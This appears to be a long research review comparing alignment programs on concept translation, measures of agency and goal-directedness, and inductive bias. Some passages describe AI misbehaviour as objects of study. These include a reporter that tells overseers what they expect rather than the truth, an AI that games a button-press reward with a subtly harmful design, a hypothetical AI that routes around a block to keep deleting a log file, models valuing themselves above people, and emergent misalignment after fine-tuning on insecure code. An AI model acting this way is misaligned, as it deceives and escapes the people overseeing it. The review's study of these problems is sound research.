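Singular learning theory mainly offers tools for locating structures in a network. Susceptibilities, for example, can show which components respond together to certain data. But singular learning theory has no theory of reference, which would explain what makes a structure represent one thing rather than another, so we can't use it to tell whether a component represents the diamond or only its image.

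Singular learning theory could still be useful for the vault, where the two kinds of reporter fit the training data equally well, like Wang and Murfet's two bracket rules. If the free-energy formula describes the training well, training should favor the reporter with the lower local learning coefficient. It isn't obvious whether that is the human simulator or the direct translator. A human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from pictures, while a direct translator needs a map from the predictor's concepts to human ones, and that map could be short or extremely long. *Prizes for ELK proposals* treats arbitrarily severe mismatches between the two sets of concepts as the hard case.

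The four programs differ in how much they depend on matching an AI's concepts to ours. The natural abstractions program can't succeed without translating between the two. Kosoy needs a definition before she can state what an aligned agent should achieve, and she needs translation when the goal has to come from a person. Selection theorems may show what has to be matched. Murfet and his colleagues can study how data shapes a network without matching anything, and they need a theory of reference only to say what a structure means.

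### Do different minds converge on the same concepts?

If separately trained systems tend to learn the same concepts, and those concepts are also ours, translation may be fairly easy. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, proposes a well-known version of this idea: as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text. A survey of AI safety research lists the paper among the relevant work in its entry *Natural abstractions*.

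One way to test for this is to give two networks the same items, such as pictures, and compare which items each network treats as similar. If three of a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, the overlap for that picture is 0.3. A high average overlap shows that the networks organise the items in similar ways, but not that they share any particular concept, let alone one that satisfies the conditions in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

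The older evidence is mixed. Researchers have found the same features and small circuits in different image networks, and activity inside deep networks predicts human brain activity fairly well. But image networks trained on a standard collection of photographs rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. One explanation is that people learn from moving scenes, while the networks learned from still pictures. If that is right, convergence depends on similar experience as well as on the structure of the world.

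Wentworth accepts that concepts depend on data. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but he expects them to recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they encounter it. In an early discussion of the evidence, he thought it at least 85% likely that the things human values refer to are natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, because they differ so much between cultures.

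Even when a network has the right concept, it may be hard to locate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split a network's activity into features, which researchers hope will correspond to single concepts. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Changing a feature's strength to steer the network's behaviour often affected many concepts at once, even in idealised settings. A feature can therefore appear to match one concept when researchers observe it, but affect others when they steer it.

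*A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, argues that the writing on natural latents has too few concrete examples and connects them too loosely to the mathematics. A commenter proposed chairs as a hard case. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common physically, but they belong together because one person can sit on each. An AI that never sits might have no use for the category itself, but it would need it to predict the behavior of people who do.

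An AI may also have concepts that people lack. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that human languages aren't adequate for describing what models learn, and proposes inventing new words for machine concepts. This is the paper's position rather than a measured result. If it is correct, people might be able to state their goals in terms an AI shares and still not understand its plans.

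### Shared concepts without shared goals

A common reply is that a capable AI will understand what people mean anyway. One commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argued that people could find the matching variables in an AI's model just by describing their concepts in English. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI whose training rewards it whenever a person presses a button. The person promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may understand exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

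The commenter thought this was a problem of motivation, separate from the problem of pointers, and the distinction is a good one. An AI can accurately represent human values as a fact about people without having any goal that refers to those values. Understanding accurately what its trainers want could even help a badly motivated AI deceive them.

Still, the objection shows only that matching concepts isn't enough. According to *Convergence of abstractions*, a research summary, a match could help because engineers could point a relatively simple optimiser at the representation of human values in a system's world model, if that representation were accurate enough. The summary calls this plan far from sufficient, and the results on steering suggest that pointing the optimiser could be difficult.

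An experiment modelled on the vault could show whether the problem is easier than ARC feared. Researchers would train reporters only on cases that people can judge from the cameras, then test them on, say, 1,000 cases of tampering in which a hidden sensor had recorded what really happened. A human simulator would get nearly all of these wrong, while a direct translator would get nearly all of them right. If ordinary training usually produced direct translators, across different networks and kinds of tampering that nobody had planned for, translation would require almost no extra work.

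Showing that all four programs share this problem would take a different result. Murfet's approach is the best place to look, because it seems to need matching the least. If researchers could choose training data that reliably prevented unforeseen failures, without identifying what the network's structures refer to, then at least one program would not need to solve the matching problem. If their networks instead kept failing specifically where human and machine concepts differ, and only a method of matching those concepts fixed the failures, Wentworth would have a much stronger case for ranking the problem first.

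## Must agency be defined before it can be aligned?

An engineer who has matched an AI's concept of a diamond to the human one still doesn't know whether the AI wants the diamond, or wants anything at all. Research on selection theorems tries to find out by proving in advance which training processes produce agents. Another approach is to measure how much a finished system behaves like an agent. The first approach partly depends on the second, because proving that training produces agents requires a definition of an agent.

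*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* focuses on agents because the AIs Kosoy worries about would build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan towards bad goals. The AI she hopes will protect people from them would do the same with a good goal. She therefore wants to be able to recognise both kinds, including agents that nobody meant to build.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

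Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores a policy by adding up the rewards it earns in every computable environment, weighting each environment by 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest program. AIXI maximises essentially the same sum.

Kosoy finds two main defects in this measure. The first is that a program's length depends on the universal machine (roughly, the programming language) it is written for. Suppose only two environments matter, a maze and a card game. On one machine, the program for the maze is 3 bits long and the program for the card game is 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. A policy that earns 1 in the maze and 0 in the card game scores 0.125, while a policy that earns 0 in the maze and 1 in the card game scores about 0.016. On another machine the two lengths are swapped, which reverses the ranking of the policies.

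Changing machines alters the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, so theorists usually tolerate this kind of dependence. Three bits hardly matter in a description of a million, but Legg and Hutter's score puts the length in an exponent, so three bits change a weight by a factor of eight. Kosoy knows of no useful theorem that limits the effect.

The second defect is that the measure assumes a goal. Legg and Hutter treat reward as one of the things an agent observes, so they rate every policy by how much of it the policy collects. A chess program that could force a draw against any opponent would be remarkable engineering, but it would score nothing in an environment that rewards only wins.

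Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to weight those environments by simplicity.

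### Kosoy's measure of agency

Kosoy's alternative is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It has no fixed goal. To score a policy, one searches for the goal and the prior that make the policy look most like an agent, and subtracts a penalty if they are complicated. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the formula as

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where U is a utility function and M is a machine that determines the agent's prior. The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π does. So the first term is the length of the shortest program that does as well as π, and the second is the length of the shortest description of the goal and prior together.

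The drawing program now gets credit for its skill, because "force a draw" takes few bits to add to the rules of chess and presumably no short program can do it against strong opponents. A rock scores close to zero, because a very short program can also do nothing. A computable policy can't score much more than the length of its own program, because that program is always one of the candidates that do as well. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI's score is infinite because no program can match it.

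This also removes most of the dependence on the choice of machine. An unusual prior is allowed, but the bits needed to describe it count against the score. Changing the machine used to count those bits changes every score by at most a fixed amount, and a few bits make little difference to a policy that scores in the thousands.

In one variant, Kosoy measures how rare success is, instead of the length of the shortest successful program. The measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well as π. If one policy in 1,024 (2^10) does, the result is 10 bits. If the goal and prior take 4 bits to describe, subtracting those leaves 6 bits.

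The two versions can differ. Suppose the shortest successful program is 12 bits long. A random draw that favours short programs picks it about once in 4,096 tries, but other successful programs might raise the chance of drawing any successful program to one in 1,024. The rarity version then gives 10 bits before the penalty, and Kosoy's main version gives 12. She slightly prefers the main version because she knows more about its properties. Whether the two always agree to within a constant is an open problem.

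The score depends on how the random policy is drawn. A commenter on a written summary of one of Kosoy's talks asked what would happen if every sequence of actions were equally likely. Suppose a robot chooses among four actions on each of 1,000 turns, and its program is 500 bits long. The chance of matching its behaviour by luck is 1 in 4^1,000, which adds 2,000 bits to the score. Describing the goal "do exactly what this robot does" takes only about 500 bits, which are subtracted. The robot would therefore score about 1,500 however pointless its behaviour was, and more if it ran for longer. If the draw favours short programs instead, the chance of picking the robot's policy is at least about 1 in 2^500. Matching it then adds only about 500 bits, and subtracting the length of the goal's description cancels them.

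Kosoy expects most randomly generated policies to score low on the measure, but has not proved it. The measure also inherits AIXI's other problems, including uncomputability, so nobody can use it to score a real network. For now it is a proposed definition of agency, and a practical version would need a theory of limited computation, which researchers in her program are still looking for.

### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

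In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann doubt that a search for the best-fitting goal can work when the agent may be irrational. A woman who loses nearly every game of chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. Observers see only the resulting policy, p(R).

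Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't remove this ambiguity, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI that is trying to help could therefore do badly. For any policy it adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. If the worst is 100 points, the AI can't rule out a regret of at least 50.

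The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work either, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They give three:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the same behaviour for every reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst available action.

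Each absurd explanation is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because one can calculate the behaviour from it. A sensible account of someone's wishes and biases contains more information than their behaviour does, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Suppose the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe. The absurd explanations might take 1,010, while a sensible one takes 300 for the goals and 800 for the biases, or 1,100 in total. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another explanation that is about as simple.

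These results are not fully formal. One could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, so the argument applies only to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled what those are. Still, it is hard to see why a reasonable language would favour sensible accounts of human psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that no observation can establish. People often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions.

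Kosoy thinks a goal can be inferred from behaviour, and she gives a measure for doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann add the length of the goal to the length of the planner and look for a small total. Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal from the length of the shortest program that serves it as well as the person does, and looks for a large difference. In the example, the goal of doing exactly what the person does takes about 1,000 bits, and so does the shortest program that achieves it, so the score is about zero. If the shortest such program for the sensible 300-bit goal is 700 bits long, that goal scores 400. Her measure doesn't require a description of the person's biases, although they lower the score by making the person's performance easier to match.

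Kosoy scores goals by how well a policy achieves them, which assumes that agents are usually good at getting what they want. This assumption excludes the planner who always picks the worst action. Kosoy's approach is a good answer to the argument from simplicity, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's more general claim that observers need assumptions of this kind.

The chess player shows where the assumption is weakest. If she wants to win, many short programs do as well as she does, and if she wants to lose, a program that resigns on the first move does better. Both goals score low, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. Kosoy accepts something like this, since she expects a stable answer only for strongly agentic policies and says a rock has no canonical goal. Even at that extreme, her first conjecture about when a policy determines its utility function was false as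 stated, though other versions may be true. People are somewhere between rocks and AIXI, so it is uncertain how well the method would infer a user's values.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

A measure that people can calculate has to give up some of this generality. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

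Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score it, they consider a family of imaginary mice that want the cheese with different degrees of competence, and are otherwise as random as possible. They find the one that best predicts the real mouse, which is the one that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is how much better its predictions are than a coin toss. Using natural logarithms,

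0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because reliably missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than reliably getting it, though they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

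An agent's goal-directedness can be scored against a known utility function or, if the goal is unknown, by searching over many possible utility functions and taking the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both methods on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. Both scores fell when they made the agent choose at random more often.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards them. An agent can therefore look as if it has a narrower goal than the one it was trained on just because it takes the shortest route.

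MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an agent can influence next week only through tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed towards some aspect of tomorrow as it does towards next week. If this carries over to advanced AI, people could find evidence of a long plan before it finishes, but they would have to measure the right aspects of tomorrow.

The choice of what to measure is the method's main weakness. If the outcome measured is a system's own actions, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, since one can always invent a goal of acting that way. Kosoy avoids this by penalising complicated goals. MacDermott and colleagues instead leave the actions out of the list of outcomes, and therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. An informative test would need to measure something else, such as whether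 a file still exists after the model has had access to a computer. If the model's goal concerns an outcome that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

The score also depends on the situations a system encounters. Two agents that behave identically except on their first move may end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores. The method also requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation for environments much larger than a grid.

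*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that these problems can't be fixed. It finds conceptual and technical faults in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and similar faults in attempts to identify goals by probing a network's internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

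MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of this, since they describe the score as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables. A measure that depends on the observer's choices can still be useful. Speed, for example, depends on what it is measured against, yet police can catch speeding drivers because everyone agrees to measure it against the road. But nobody has yet found an equally obvious choice of variables for a language model.

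### Do language models have coherent preferences?

A simpler approach is to ask language models what they prefer and check whether their answers are consistent. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of outcomes to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, and told each model to choose the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated questions with the options swapped and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

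With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the most informative ones. They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is better by 1 on average and each outcome has a variance of 0.5, a language model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

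Larger models answered more decisively, and more consistently when the same comparison was reworded. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a circular preference among three outcomes a quarter of the time, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also report some disturbing preferences, including cases where models valued themselves above people. When they changed one model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in situations outside its training.

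These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's stated preferences are just noise, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has goals. A price list ranks 500 products consistently, and it has no goals. A language model might rank outcomes by how warmly people write about them, and that ranking could be perfectly consistent without influencing what the model does when given a task. Kosoy's measure and MEG would both require evidence that the model brings about the outcomes it ranks highly.

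The format of the questions also hides one kind of incoherence, incomplete preferences. The flatmates who refused to swap flats in either direction weren't indifferent, because a small discount didn't change their minds. A model with preferences like theirs still has to answer "A" or "B", and if its answers are evenly split, it looks indifferent. Researchers could check by making one option slightly better, which should lead an indifferent model to favor that option. Without such a test, decisive answers are only weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete.

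### Understanding training without defining agency

Singular learning theory raises the question of whether anyone needs a definition of agency, because researchers can estimate local learning coefficients and susceptibilities without deciding whether a network is an agent. In the experiment with cheese on a grid, they could describe the flaw in the agent's middle phase, when it headed for the top-left region, without a theory of goals.

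They did, however, know what the agent was supposed to do and everything it could do on the grid. In a system that acts in the world, the difference between a bad habit and a bad goal becomes important. Suppose an AI keeps deleting a log file, and its developers block the command it uses. That solves the problem if the deletion was a habit, but if the AI's goal is to get rid of the file, it will look for another way. Developers who can't tell these cases apart won't know whether their fix has worked.

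Researchers could still investigate a suspected goal by blocking one route to it after another, without agreeing on a general definition of agency. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that true goals may still predict behaviour well after circumstances change, while spurious ones may not. So a definition probably isn't needed to find and correct many dangerous goals. It is closer to being necessary for proving that a network has no such goal, because blocking routes tests only the routes people have thought of, and a low score on MEG may mean only that they measured the wrong outcomes.

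The strongest support for Kosoy's ordering would be a measure of agency that revealed risks no other method could. Researchers might use it to score 200 networks trained on the same data, then change the environment so that the usual route to an unintended goal no longer works. If high-scoring networks found new routes and low-scoring ones didn't, and neither ordinary tests nor learning coefficients had predicted the difference, there would be a practical reason to define agency early. If learning coefficients and susceptibilities predicted it just as well, Murfet could reasonably leave the definition until later. A theorem that predicted from the training environment alone which networks would score highly would favour Wentworth's approach, although someone would still have to define the measure.

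For language models, the most useful finding would be whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured affect what a model does. If those preferences predicted a model's actions over a long task, even when pursuing them made it worse at the task it had been given, it would be hard to dismiss them as a pattern in its answers. If they had no effect on its actions, low rates of circular preference would be a poor reason to treat the model as an agent.

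## Is generalization the problem the programs have in common?

A measure of agency can score the solution a network learned, but it doesn't explain why training produced that solution and not another that fits the data equally well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a separate research problem. Infinitely many functions match any training set and differ elsewhere, and a learner's inductive bias determines which of them it learns. The optimiser, the network's architecture, the order of the data and even how text is split into pieces all contribute to that bias. AISI lists questions from both singular learning theory and Kosoy's agenda under this heading, so perhaps the four programs are working on the same problem under different names.

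### Where the question enters each program

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that two agents make the same predictions about the things they both observe. Suppose Alice and Bob have each seen a thousand swans in Europe, all white. Alice expects swans to be white everywhere, while Bob expects their colour to vary by continent. Their predictions agree in Europe but not in Australia, so the theorem guarantees a translation between their concepts only in Europe. For an AI's concepts to match people's in new situations, the AI needs similar inductive biases as well as similar data.

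A selection theorem describes what all successful systems have in common, but it can't be used to predict which of them training will find. For example, training might find a compact world model or an enormous table of answers that passes the same tests. Wentworth's informal argument that selection favours broad peaks is already a claim about inductive bias, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures that breadth more exactly.

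Kosoy wants to design a learner's bias. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls the prior she is looking for a "frugal universal prior". It must favour simple hypotheses, cover realistic worlds, and meet two conditions on speed. For each hypothesis, an algorithm must be able to find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the hypothesis and the agent's history. And if the world has no traps, some practical algorithm must be able to learn with low regret.

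These requirements conflict, and giving AIXI's programs a time limit doesn't reconcile them. Kosoy suspects this is because a time limit has nothing to do with how a program is built from parts. She would prefer a language that can describe only worlds that are easy to plan in. One candidate builds worlds in just two ways, by putting independent parts side by side and by nesting fast processes inside slow ones. Planning in these worlds is fast, but these two operations probably can't describe much of the real world, and Kosoy lists finding more operations as future work.

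Murfet and his colleagues instead study the bias that networks already have, which Kosoy thinks may be close to the prior she wants.

Inductive bias matters to all four programs, but they need different things from it. Wentworth needs people and machines to have similar biases, whatever those biases are. Kosoy needs a bias that allows fast planning, but fast planning doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know why a network accepts `))((`. Understanding inductive bias also wouldn't be enough for any program that has to specify a goal, since a learner with a perfectly understood bias can still learn the wrong thing from the wrong data.

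### Networks as programs

Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind the Solomonoff prior, measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them on some universal machine. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. Much of agent foundations uses this theory, so a link between it and singular learning theory would let researchers apply results about ideal agents to neural networks.

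Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) builds part of that link. It starts with a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all the programs of some fixed length. Suppose that length is 30 bits, and the shortest program that generates the data has only 10. Any 20 bits of junk can follow those 10 bits, so at least 2^20 of the 2^30 programs make the right predictions. The learner therefore gives the right predictions a starting probability of at least 1/1,024.

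Bushnaq's learner can make at most 10 bits more error in total than someone who knew the true program from the start. A learner's error is 1 bit if it gives what actually happens a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gives it 1/1,024. The proof requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. Standard singular learning theory assumes that every example is drawn independently from one distribution, so it has trouble with a network that learns to recognise animals outdoors and then has to recognise them indoors.

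He then replaces programs with the parameter settings of a network. Let w* be a setting that predicts well. If every setting is equally likely at the start, the learner's total error after n predictions is at most

error of w* + nε + log₂(V / V(ε))

where V is the volume of all the parameter settings, and V(ε) is the volume of those whose predictions stay within ε bits of w*'s on every possible input. Suppose that for an ε of 0.001, these settings take up one part in 2^1,000 of the whole. After 100,000 predictions, the learner has made at most 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 bits more error than w*, or about 0.011 bits per prediction. The LLC also describes how such a volume shrinks, but it requires the predictions to match only on average over the training data.

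Bushnaq proves this bound, which is an advance because it covers changes in the data. But it requires the learner to see the right answer after each prediction, and an AI in use often doesn't. It also limits only the total error, so the errors may all come together when conditions change. A bound of 1,100 bits, for example, would allow the learner to give the truth a probability of 1/1,024 on 110 occasions.

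The bound is useful only if some setting predicts well in the new conditions and isn't too hard to specify. Bushnaq doesn't know why real-world problems so often have such efficient solutions. He suggests the reason may be related to why much of the world abstracts well, in which case Wentworth's hypothesis would help explain generalisation.

He also doesn't prove that networks have the same bias as programs. He conjectures that a learner using programs would do almost as well as one using a network, apart from a penalty for describing the network, and thinks something like this is true. He thinks the reverse, which would matter more for Kosoy, is false for networks in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, which can't imitate a computer. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, since these can imitate a computer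 with limited memory. When he tried to prove this, he found it hard to stop the unused parameters from interfering with the computation.

Ordinary training may also miss solutions that a Bayesian learner would find. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a dialogue that includes Bushnaq, discusses a network that must compute from a string of bits whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. With 30 bits there are about a billion possible subsets, but a few dozen examples are usually enough to find the right one with simple algebra. Networks struggle to learn this rule even though it is short.

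### Programs as points on a loss landscape

Murfet and his colleagues asked what singular learning theory implies about programs. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) explained how a program's Kolmogorov complexity limits its local learning coefficient (LLC). In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) developed the mathematics behind the preference for error-tolerant programs that Murfet had described to Filan.

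A universal machine runs a program by reading instructions from a tape. Murfet and Troiani let each reading go wrong with some small probability and treat these probabilities as parameters. An ordinary program is then a point in a continuous space, with a loss that rises as errors start to change its output. A polynomial with the same LLC serves as a close stand-in for this loss. They prove that one can work out the polynomial's shape by counting the error patterns that make the program give a wrong answer.

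One of their examples is a small machine that accepts strings of As and Bs if they contain an A. Its instructions can go wrong in 30 ways. On strings of one or two letters, 24 of these errors never change the answer on their own. Among the other six, two combinations have effects that cancel out at first. The loss therefore curves in only four of the 30 directions.

In general, if a program with d parameters still works after any k reading errors, its LLC is at most

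d / (2(k + 1))

For the 24 harmless directions alone, d is 24 and k is 1, so the bound is 6, half the LLC of a regular model with 24 parameters. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different LLCs, and a Bayesian learner can assign one a higher posterior probability than the other.

The theorems assume that some program in the space fits the data perfectly, that there are finitely many inputs, and that every program runs for the same fixed number of steps. The machine also handles only programs with a given set of symbols and states, so it is not quite universal. Murfet and Troiani argue that these restrictions are mild, although they admit that the fixed number of steps is a limitation.

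The dependence on the choice of machine is a more serious problem. A machine could recognise part of a program and look up the answer in a built-in table instead of running it. Errors inside that part would then no longer matter, so the loss would no longer reflect its structure. As with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, no known theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters.

Neither result provides the prior Kosoy wants. The learners weigh every program or parameter setting at once, which is far too slow, and they only predict, so the results don't show that planning would be fast. Together, the two results make it more plausible that networks and programs have related biases, and they show where a proof is still missing.

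### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who worked on why networks generalise before he studied how AI systems learn rewards, doubts that singular learning theory explains generalisation at all. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he describes a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to read handwritten digits from 50,000 images. The network could fit those images in countless ways that fail on new ones, yet it usually reads new ones correctly. The theory's explanation seems to be that learners prefer solutions with low LLCs, that these solutions are simple functions, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse accepts that a Bayesian learner with unlimited data prefers low LLCs, but objects that nothing in the theory guarantees that low-LLC solutions are simple functions.

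His example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower LLC because its coefficient is a product of five parameters, which can change in many ways without changing the product. The learner would then be biased toward the more complicated function.

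The example doesn't work as stated. At x = 1, the prediction is the sum of the five coefficients. Changing θ₁ always changes that sum, so the data constrain exactly one direction near every solution, and every solution has an LLC of 1/2. Even if the data determined all five coefficients separately, the LLC would be 5/2 whether the true function were 1 or x⁴. Murfet, replying to an earlier version of the example, wasn't sure which solution had the lower LLC.

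But Murfet granted the general point. Someone could set up a model so that the loss rises as w² around a simple function and as w⁴ around a complicated one. The complicated function would then have the lower LLC, and the theory would correctly predict that the model learns it, even though it is a bad choice.

Murfet answered that there are two notions of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a program from scratch. The LLC measures how much more information it takes to make an almost correct solution slightly more accurate, using the parameters a particular model has. He expects the two to be related but not identical. He also split the puzzle of generalisation in two, asking how models with so many parameters can generalise at all and why neural networks in particular do. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question.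 He agreed that it doesn't yet answer the second, which would require facts about networks and the data they are trained on, and he accepted that introductions to the theory had led some readers to believe it did.

Skalse said this was exactly his criticism. Other researchers tried to supply the missing facts. One pointed out that the polynomial model's parameters have the same freedom everywhere, while a network's parameters have more freedom when it computes something simple. For example, if a network's output is a curve made of straight segments and two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them becomes invisible and can move without changing the curve. A curve with fewer visible joints therefore leaves more parameters free.

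Another imagined a four-neuron network learning from data generated by a three-neuron network. The spare neuron gives the learner extra freedom, so small networks are easy for larger ones to learn. Skalse replied that this explains generalisation only if the real world resembles a small network. He is right that some assumption about the world is unavoidable, and Bushnaq's unexplained efficient predictors are the same assumption in another form.

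Skalse's own explanation is that if someone chose a network's parameters at random, the chance of getting a particular function would fall exponentially with its complexity. He thinks ordinary training resembles drawing at random from the settings that fit the data, so it usually finds simple functions. One reader showed that complicated functions can't take up much of the parameter space in almost any model with a short definition, including polynomials. This is because a function that takes up a large share of the space can be described briefly by pointing to its region. Networks must differ from other models in that many useful simple functions take up plenty of their parameter space, and Skalse's argument doesn't explain why.

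Skalse, though a critic of the theory, considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling, while Murfet thinks the gap is bigger. A commenter pointed out that some networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2, memorise the training examples when they could have learned the rule. The commenter thinks nobody can explain this without distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian learning. Someone replied that a Bayesian learner would also memorise occasionally, so the question is whether networks do it more often than the theory predicts. Experiments would have to settle that, and also whether it matters that the theorems need unlimited data, as Skalse complains. Murfet says the free-energy formula has worked surprisingly well with small datasets in toy models, but he doesn't know whether it will for language models.

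### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model that had already had safety training on code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Both "write insecure code" and "be harmful" fit the training data, and fine-tuning had moved the model some way towards the second, broader solution.

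A survey of experts taken before this result was published showed that it was highly unexpected, according to Turner, Soligo and colleagues in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Later work, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews, found the effect in models of many sizes and families, sometimes after only a tiny change to the weights.

It is hard to give one figure for how often this happens. The same review cites evidence that the rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers or use a different threshold. The rate also varies between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports harmlessness scores from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, where higher is safer.

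Several researchers have tried to explain why models learn the broad solution. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a study in which a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow training data than a narrowly misaligned one. Zhang and colleagues add that the study found the general solution easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. This fits the free-energy formula, because "be harmful" needs no extra machinery to recognise when the topic is code. If stability means that small changes to the weights do little damage, it is also close to what the LLC measures. But this explanation came after the results were known. A better test would be to estimate the LLCs of both solutions and predict before training which one the model will learn.

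Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning rate schedule could lead a model to a narrower solution instead of the broad one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for a schedule that produced safer answers elsewhere at the same training loss. They found no meaningful case of this. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the narrow data more closely were also more broadly misaligned. This suggests that the data and the loss matter more than the path training takes, although they tested the schedules on only one model and dataset.

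Another of their results does not fit well with the idea that the model simply learns to be harmful. They collected chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning may partly erase earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. The models' harmlessness scores on individual questions also correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with those of the original model before any safety training. So which solutions are easy probably depends on what the model learned earlier, and a prior based only on program length would not account for this.

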